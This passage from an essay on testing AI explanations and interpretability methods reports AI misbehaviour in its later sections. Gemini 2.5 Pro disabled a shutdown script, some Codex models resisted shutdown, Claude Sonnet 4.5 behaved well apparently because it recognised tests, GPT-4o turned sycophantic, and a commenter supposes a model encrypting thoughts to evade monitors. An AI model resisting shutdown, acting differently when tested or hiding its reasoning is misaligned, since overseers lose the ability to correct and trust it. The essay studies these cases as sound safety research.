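Methods that helped the simulated user a great deal also helped people, though much less. Small differences in the simulated results did not reliably predict how people would do. For example, SHAP gave the simulated user a slight advantage on the second task, but people who saw its explanations did worse than people who saw none.

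The first task is weaker evidence than it looks because the simulated user saw an explanation of each input whose output it had to predict. Hase and Bansal withheld such explanations from their participants. With 100 training examples instead of 16, the simulated user reached 100 percent accuracy with LIME, perhaps because it could infer the output directly from the explanation.

Simulation can also help design a study. On the missing-values task, the simulated user given SHAP explanations was right 63 percent of the time when each case contained one data point, 84 percent with ten and 100 percent with a thousand. The team therefore showed people plots of a thousand points. But a simulated user has no human biases and never skips an explanation, and the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) concludes that simulation cannot yet replace tests on people.

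### How the later trials turned out

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared simulated analysts with the real ones in the second fraud experiment. They trained the simulated analysts on 1,000 real orders, tested them on 500 others, and measured the share of revenue lost to mistakes. They lost 9.7 percent with the fraud score alone, 10.3 percent with LIME, 8.1 percent with SHAP and 7.1 percent with TreeInterpreter. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the real analysts had not benefited from the explanations either. Martin and colleagues regard this agreement as initial evidence that simulation can help researchers choose which explanations to test.

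The evidence is weak. The 90 percent confidence interval for the fraud score alone runs from 4.7 to 12.7 percent, so a test of this size could easily have missed a useful explanation. Two tests too small to detect much will often both show no difference. The estimates also partly conflicted, since SHAP and TreeInterpreter appeared to help the simulated analysts but slightly harm the real ones. The simulated analysts were no better than the fraud score at predicting which orders a real analyst would reject, although they were not meant to imitate individual decisions.

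*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a trial that Chen and Talwalkar later summarised, is a better model for other researchers. The team ran a pilot study to work out how many participants they needed, published their hypotheses before collecting data, and used a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they were making four comparisons. At the usual threshold, four comparisons can have a 19 percent chance of at least one false positive when there is no real effect. Each of the 271 participants answered 16 questions, with up to three minutes on each to decide which of three news articles a summary described. Twelve questions were hard, and on these the model's highest-scored article was correct only a third of the time.

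| Help with the hard questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and highlights from an automatic summary | 36.7% |
| Scores and highlights of sentences similar to the summary | 58.6% |

All three differences from the scores alone were statistically significant. The most successful tool also reduced the average time per hard question from 42 to 33 seconds. Chen and Talwalkar conclude that researchers should design tools for particular tasks, whether or not those tools explain anything about a model.

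The questions probably favoured this tool. When more than one article fitted a summary, the team added a detail to the summary that appeared only in the right article. A tool that looks for each sentence of the summary in every article is well suited to finding such a detail. An editor who matches papers with reviewers has no decisive sentence to look for, so the tool's advantage may be smaller in that task.

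### What an explanation can be worth

When a trial finds no benefit, the explanation may be poor, or people may have had little to gain on that task. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to separate these possibilities. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman writes that she and her coauthors want anyone who proposes a new explanation method to name a task that it improves, and to show that the improvement follows from a model of how people will use the explanation.

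To specify a task in this sense, researchers list the possible choices, the unknown facts that determine which choice is best, the payoff for each combination, and how likely each fact is. The value of an explanation is then the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it:

value = E[ max over choices of E(payoff | explanation) ] − max over choices of E(payoff)

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions and is right 80 percent of the time. A person working alone is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the model. The explanation is a warning sign that appears in 60 percent of the cases where the model is wrong and 10 percent of those where it is right. In 1,000 cases, this gives:

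| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No warning sign | 720 | 80 | 800 |

Without the sign, the person does best by always following the model, which gives 800 right answers. With the sign, the person does best by following the model in the 800 cases without a warning, where it is right 720 times, and relying on their own judgement in the other 200. They will get 70 percent of those 200 right, or 140 instead of the model's 80. The total is 720 + 140 = 860, so the sign raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent.

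If the sign appeared in 20 percent of cases whether the model was right or wrong, the model would still be right in 80 percent of the flagged cases. The sign would have no value, and the best policy would be to ignore it. Someone who heeded it would see their accuracy drop to 78 percent.

The six-point gain also depends on people being as accurate on flagged cases as on others. If people also find the flagged cases hard and get only half of them right, accuracy rises to just 82 percent. If they get 40 percent right, they do no better than the model, and the sign doesn't improve accuracy.

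With a model of use like this one, researchers know what to look for when a trial fails. They can check whether people changed their behaviour when the sign appeared and, if so, whether those people's own answers were better than the model's. The example also casts doubt on Fok and Weld's theory that explanations must let people verify an answer. People can't use the sign to verify an answer, since the model is right in 40 percent of the flagged cases, but the sign still improves their decisions. Guo and colleagues also reject the theory, arguing that it leaves out how explanations, predictions and inputs are related.

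### Why an ideal reasoner would gain nothing

Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute an explanation from the input and the model. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation of this kind is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has the input x and the model's prediction ŷ, and who knows how likely each possible truth s is for every input. Once x and ŷ are fixed, the explanation z is fixed too, so it can't change the probabilities:

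P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

With the same probabilities, the reasoner makes the same choice and gets the same payoff. If the warning sign were computed this way, the reasoner would already know which cases the sign would flag.

By the same argument, the model's prediction is also useless to this reasoner if the reasoner has all of the model's inputs. The theorem therefore counts against explanations no more than it counts against predictions. It implies that any benefit must come from the ways real people differ from the ideal reasoner.

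People have limited time, and an explanation can save some of it. A doctor with a patient's 46 measurements and access to the model could change each measurement in turn and see how the predicted risk responds, but a graph shows this in seconds. People's knowledge is also scattered, and an explanation can prompt them to use it. A doctor who sees the asthma graph can supply the fact about intensive care, which neither the model nor the graph contains.

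A test should match the benefit researchers expect. If an explanation saves time, participants need a realistic deadline, because people with unlimited time might do just as well without it. If it works by prompting expert knowledge, a study of lay people will miss the benefit.

Guo and colleagues recommend two checks before a trial. The first compares the best possible performance by someone who uses all the information in the input with the best performance by someone who makes the same choice every time. If the two are close, no explanation can add much. For the second, researchers collect the decisions people make without explanations and estimate how much of the available information those decisions already reflect. For texts and images, researchers have to group similar inputs before they can make these estimates. Otherwise every input is unique, and someone who had memorised the answers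 would appear perfect.

Guo and colleagues tried these checks on two published experiments by other teams. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Heat maps raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and similar example reviews raised it by eight. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and their effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues write that their framework would have predicted this failure, but they already knew the results. A prediction published before a new trial would be more convincing.

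With the hotel reviews, heat maps of randomly chosen words raised accuracy by seven points (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 10). Most of the benefit of the real heat maps may therefore not have come from the words they highlighted, and a test can detect this only by comparing real explanations with fake ones.

### A fair comparison for tools that look inside models

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, proposes a related test for discoveries about the inside of a model. Researchers should use the discovery to achieve a goal that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and should get better results than the best alternative method with the same data and access. Making a model more honest is such a goal, but finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour is not, because only interpretability tools can do that. If the goal is honesty, the alternatives should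 include telling the model to be honest, showing it examples of honest answers and training it on those examples.

Marks accepts artificial problems as tests, since the aim is to show that a discovery is real and matters for something. One of his projects shows how hard it is to find the strongest alternative to compare a method against. He and his colleagues wanted to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, although gender and profession coincided perfectly in the labelled data. Their method, SHIFT, found and disabled units in a language model that seemed to represent gender. It did well against the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that a much simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training the classifier, was competitive.

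He points out that deleting words would not work on every similar problem, but that SHIFT might not either. Until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails, he worries that SHIFT is only an elaborate way to delete words.

A fair comparison must also specify what the competing methods are allowed to use. If new biographies could be collected in which gender and profession did not coincide, ordinary training on them would almost certainly beat SHIFT. Marks would exclude such data from a first demonstration, but an engineer who can afford to collect it has no reason to exclude it.

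*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* suggests how to find tasks where interpretability could outperform other methods. Interpretability is unlikely to help train an accurate classifier when the training data resemble the cases it will be used on, because ordinary methods are very good at that. It has a better chance when engineers cannot get suitable data, for instance because all the data they can collect contain a misleading cue, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records.

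### How many decisions are enough?

The size of a study determines which effects it can detect. To compare two groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of independent decisions in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Suppose people are right 84 percent of the time with a model's advice, and researchers hope an explanation will raise this to 87 percent. The sum in brackets is 0.1344 + 0.1131 = 0.2475, and the squared difference is 0.0009, so each group needs about 2,160 decisions. To detect a rise from 84 to 84.5 percent, each group would need about 83,000, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

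Researchers can calculate an explanation's value to find a realistic difference to plan for. The warning sign could raise accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, and a study would need about 610 decisions per group to detect that gain. But a gain that large assumes that everyone uses the sign perfectly. If people achieve only half of it, the study needs about 2,600 decisions per group.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, but 20 decisions by one person are not, because some people are better at the task than others. When each person makes m decisions, researchers multiply the required number of decisions, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Detecting the rise from 84 to 87 percent then takes about 4,200 decisions from some 210 people in each group, instead of the 108 people who would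 be enough if all the decisions were independent.

Davis and colleagues write that if the groups do not differ significantly, the hypothesis that an explanation is useful has been falsified. That conclusion is too strong for a small study. If two groups of 500 independent decisions both reached 84 percent accuracy, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4.5 to +4.5 percentage points, so the explanation could still be worth having. Reporting the interval lets readers judge whether a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

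### Common errors

Readers can often spot a flawed test from the description of its method. The examples in the table come from experiments discussed in this and earlier sections.

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No group with advice alone | The study compares explained advice only with no advice | Anaesthetists who used SHAP |
| No fake explanation | Nobody can tell whether the content of the explanation mattered | Heat maps for huskies and wolves, in the original LIME study |
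| Weak rival | The advantage shrinks when someone improves the rival | Autoencoder probes that read every token |
| Explanation gives away the answer | Accuracy close to 100 percent on a hard task | Simulated users who predicted outputs with LIME |
| Only faulty models | Trust falls, but perhaps it would fall for a sound model too | The same husky study |
| Unrealistic mix of cases | The test has far more of one outcome than the job does | Fraud in half of the orders that Jesus and colleagues used, against 15 percent at work |
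| Measure that ignores costs | The ranking changes when mistakes have a price | LIME, with the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue |
| Answers treated as independent | The analysis counts far more observations than people | 2,016 answers about food from 84 people |
| Many comparisons | One or two successes among many attempts | Two significant gains in 20 comparisons of ways to predict a model |
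| Small study taken as proof of no effect | The confidence interval is missing or includes a worthwhile gain | Simulated fraud analysts tested on 500 orders |

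## Is usefulness the right standard?

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team asks researchers to judge their work by measured results on practical tasks. The critics of 2016 to 2022 had asked for much the same, but this team had spent years on the opposite approach. Some researchers objected that usefulness is the wrong standard, or that nobody can apply it yet.

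### What the team changed

The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, to turn out well. AGI doesn't exist yet, so the team can't test methods on it. Instead, the team picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models and that should track the goal. If the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

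The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 percent of the time, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. Sonnet then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better. The vector might have caused the rise directly, by containing a concept related to misbehaviour. The team doubts this but says researchers have to check for it.

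The team had learned to distrust other measures of progress. In the first half of 2024, it worked on making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in those months because nobody knew what a smaller error would make possible. The team learned more from practical tests, such as its comparison of autoencoders with linear probes.

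The team also wants researchers to try the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it was warned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and guessed that the cause was a conflict between its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they stopped without examining its internal state. The diagnosis may not extend to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

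### How much of this is new?

Lipton asked for a stated objective and evidence of meeting it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for measured results on tasks. Krishnan advised pursuing the underlying goal by any method that works, which describes the Gemini investigation well.

Google DeepMind's position differs from Doshi-Velez and Kim's in what a test can establish. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, the best evidence comes from the intended users doing the real task. A hospital can run that experiment if it has the money, but Google DeepMind can't, because the systems it worries about don't exist yet.

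The meaning of "useful" has also shifted. The earlier critics considered an explanation useful if people who read it did better at a task. Subtracting a vector from Sonnet's activations helped Anthropic test the model, but it does not explain anything to anyone. The team accepts that its proposal covers more than interpretability and does not think the label matters.

The manifesto does not claim to be original. Its acknowledgements thank people who made these points earlier, including Been Kim (who wrote the 2017 paper with Doshi-Velez), Stephen Casper (who worked on the survey by Räuker and colleagues) and Jacob Steinhardt (Lipton's co-author in 2018). The list does not name Lipton, Doshi-Velez or Krishnan, though it ends with "likely many others". Other recent papers make the link to earlier work explicit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and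 colleagues, 2026) names Lipton, Miller, and Doshi-Velez and Kim as precursors. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites Krishnan and proposes judging research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability.

### Would this standard end basic science?

The most valuable discoveries often have uses that nobody could have foreseen. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before developing their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world while considering only plans likely to succeed within ten years. On this view, a field that demands results on present tasks will make many small improvements but miss the breakthroughs.

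Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argues for curiosity with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, which was practical work of great value. In 1609 Galileo used their glass to build a better telescope, and the Venetian senators doubled his salary after he showed them ships fifty miles away. He then turned it to the sky, where it had no such practical use, and found moons circling Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance for discovery because it gives people a second example of thinking, one they can take apart.

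Orgad and colleagues describe an example from within the field, a 2021 study that proposed viewing certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores facts. The study recommended no particular action and would have scored zero on a practical task at the time, but it helped inspire later methods for changing what a model treats as fact.

Google DeepMind's manifesto describes a project that is awkward for the view that interpretability should be judged by its usefulness. The project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. After a month or two of trying things without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. This finally gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening the direction would make the model harder to jailbreak.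 Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

These stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember the curiosity that produced something valuable. To know whether undirected research is worthwhile, we would also need to count the projects that produced nothing valuable. Galileo's curiosity also had a direction. A reader pointed out to Bau that Galileo had long worked on the major scientific questions of his day, and Bau revised the essay to mention the dispute over whether the Earth circles the Sun. The moons mattered so much because they bore on that dispute.

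Google DeepMind asks for something similar. Its researchers may explore freely for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, but must then find a prediction that could fail. In one project, researchers compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason. The two differed most at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

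The team agrees that some of the field should do undirected work, but its members disagree about how much. They argue only that the next researcher should probably choose practical work, because too many researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity. They offer no figures for this and admit that they find it hard to tell whether reverse engineering is overcrowded.

The time limit is more open to criticism. The team advises against extending a two-week exploration more than once if no proxy task has been found, which allows four weeks in total. The Assistant project may have needed twice that. The team answers that Lindsey's group can safely ignore the limit because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. But a young researcher with an equally good idea could not justify more time on those grounds.

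In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field and is frank about its record. He gives examples of analysis that led to better models, and notes that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. But he has no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals contributed. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still fund interpretability for the long term, because he expects such testing to fail eventually.

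### Can a method win the task and miss the danger?

A proxy task is useful only to the extent that performance on it predicts performance on the real problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". If 95 percent of the lies in a benchmark come with an admission, the detector will catch 95 percent of them. But if a later model admits to only 5 percent of its lies, the detector will miss nearly all of them, and no one could have predicted this from the benchmark score.

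This has probably happened in a milder form. In Anthropic's auditing game with human teams, some investigators had access to training data that included documents plainly describing the planted fault. Google DeepMind admires the experiment but says that some of the solutions came close to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a goal that nobody had planted.

Joshi and colleagues explain that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about another situation only if it rules out explanations under which the method would fail there. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A detector that responds to lying and one that responds to admissions are similarly hard to tell apart on the benchmark above. Researchers need a test on which the two detectors would give different results, such as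 one containing lies without admissions.

Interpretability methods can appear to find an explanation even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "responses" using standard statistics. Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language network with random parameters. A probe could still predict from the network's activations, to some extent, whether a review was positive. They favour the pragmatic approach, but want researchers to show that a method finds more in a trained network than in a random one. This applies the logic of the randomisation tests for saliency maps to newer tools.

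The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, raises a different worry, that measuring results will crowd out understanding even if the tasks are well chosen. He describes two scoreboards, one for learning something real about a model and one for improving a chosen metric. Tools that look inside models take more resources to use than simple methods, yet they must beat those methods on the metric. Research will then survive because it won on the metric, whether or not anyone learned from it. His example is the natural language autoencoder. Its developers concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a description, and that a description may mention things the activation doesn't contain. He thinks such a tool may fail on both scoreboards, so researchers should commit to one.

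A task can test understanding directly, so the choice doesn't have to be so stark. Google DeepMind suggests asking researchers to find the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving, or to design inputs that will fool the model. The Gemini experiment was a test of this kind, since the added sentence would probably not have worked if the model had been protecting itself. Even when a prediction is correct, there can be more than one explanation for why it came true. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on models' internals, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported. Many of those claims were based on successful experiments.

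A test can be worth building even when nobody needs the answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests tools that explain why a model behaved unusually. A tool might report that a certain detail in the prompt caused the behaviour, and researchers can check this by changing the detail and running the model again. Since they could do that without the tool, a high score is useful only as a reason to trust the tool on questions nobody can check, such as whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. The paper acknowledges that this works only to the extent that causes in the prompt overlap with causes inside the model. A tool that is good at tracing behaviour to the prompt could still be bad at tracing it to a goal the model acquired in training.

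Practical tasks can be gamed, but this counts less against them because the alternatives are proxies too. Researchers who want full understanding also need to measure their progress. One measure is how accurately a method reconstructs a model's activations, which Google DeepMind worked on for half of 2024, but this accuracy has no stated connection to any danger.

### Faults that do not exist yet

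A tool that is useful on every model available today may still fail on the first dangerous one. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that will outlast those models. He compares a fix that nobody understands to repairing software by switching settings on and off until it runs. The software may break again at any time, and nobody will know why.

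One commenter on Gao's essay adds that practical tools may become less effective with use. If developers use a detector to decide which versions of a model to keep, they favour models whose bad behaviour the detector misses. A developer who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could fix it instead. Another commenter warns that, in the worst case, a model might encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor couldn't read them.

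Gao reports progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce the behaviour. The circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. He guesses that the method will extend to existing models. Every current technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that he and others can devise.

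It is also unclear what full understanding would mean. A commenter objects that large models contain far more detail than any person can hold in mind, and that being certain of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Other parts of a network also take over when researchers disable one, which makes it hard to establish what any part does. If the aim is only to give better answers than simple methods can, the commenter sees little difference between that aim and the pragmatic approach. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible, but defends pursuing it as a big gamble that would bring large benefits if it succeeded.

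In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) rate the ambitious programme high for robustness to deception and low for scalability, and the pragmatic programme medium for robustness and high for scalability. The ambitious programme's robustness rating describes what full understanding would offer if anyone achieved it. The results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

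Google DeepMind replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, at least if they arrive soon, and that the objection applies to almost all experimental safety work. If no good proxy exists yet, Google DeepMind would usually wait until models show the behaviour in question. Waiting is reasonable for a fault that first appears in a mild form, but it offers no protection against one that does serious damage the first time.

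Researchers can partly get around this by giving a current model an ability they expect later ones to have. Prefilling a model's answer with words such as "My secret is" works well today for getting it to reveal a secret. One commenter on the DeepMind post expects smarter models to recognise this trick. He suggests training a current model to do so, then checking whether tools that read its internal state still reveal the secret. The person replying in the thread accepts this as a test of one narrow prediction, but doubts that artificial models are a good place to look for general lessons. Such tests have the limit that Doshi-Velez and Kim described in 2017, because someone has to think of the danger before building it into a model.

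### Explanations that institutions owe to people

These arguments all concern what researchers or developers gain from an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that institutions can owe explanations to the people they make decisions about. She bases this on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to those with power over their lives. A worker whose employer assigns shifts by an algorithm can't plan around its rules or object to them without knowing what they are. If Vredenburgh is right, the employer could owe the worker an explanation even if a trial found that explanations didn't improve the employer's decisions.

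The EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains a version of this right, entitling people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles had actually been applied to the data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result might be. Such a description resembles the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

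The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in certain high-risk decisions. Under the Act, this right was to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems. None of these provisions makes the right depend on evidence that explanations improve decisions.

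Tests of usefulness still matter under a right of this kind, but the task changes. If the purpose is self-advocacy, researchers can give rejected applicants an explanation and count how many find a planted error in their records, or how many appeal successfully. A chart that passes no such test does little for the interest Vredenburgh wants to protect. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because the applicant will contest the wrong thing. The right also covers more than the model, since people may need to know why the institution adopted a rule, which they can't learn from any analysis of a network.

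Explanations may have value that no experiment can measure. People might be owed the reasons for a decision, as a matter of respect, even if they have no chance of changing it. Anyone who believes this has grounds to demand faithful explanations even if they prove useless in every trial.

### What would change their minds?

The two camps in the dispute over reverse engineering agree on more than the titles of their manifestos suggest. Gao and Google DeepMind both want frequent feedback from experiments, and neither accepts a convincing story as evidence. Orgad and colleagues want practical results to become a central standard but call exploratory work essential. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both manifestos, argues that each gets something important right and misses something.

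Google DeepMind has said it would welcome any method, however complex, that verifiably works on an important proxy task where simple methods fall short. If reverse engineering revealed a hidden goal in a large model after prompting and probes had failed, the team would have good reason to invest in it again. Gao's position would weaken if sparse circuits never extended beyond specially trained models, or if the strictest scores were still zero after years of effort. Yogesh's fear would gain support if research that teams had dropped because it lost to simple baselines later proved important.

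Results on safety tasks are less likely to change Bau's view, because he would study what thinking is even if the answer had no practical use. They are relevant only to how much of a safety budget such research should get. Vredenburgh's argument likewise doesn't depend on whether explanations make decisions more accurate. Evidence that people can't use explanations to contest decisions would matter more to the argument, and might favour a right to have a person review the case.

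The easiest question to test is whether tools that are useful today will stay useful on later models. Before a new model comes out, researchers could publish a list of the tools that work on the current one and predict how well each will work on the new one. Gao would presumably expect the tools that nobody understands to fail first. Developers release new models every few months, so a record of predictions would build up quickly.
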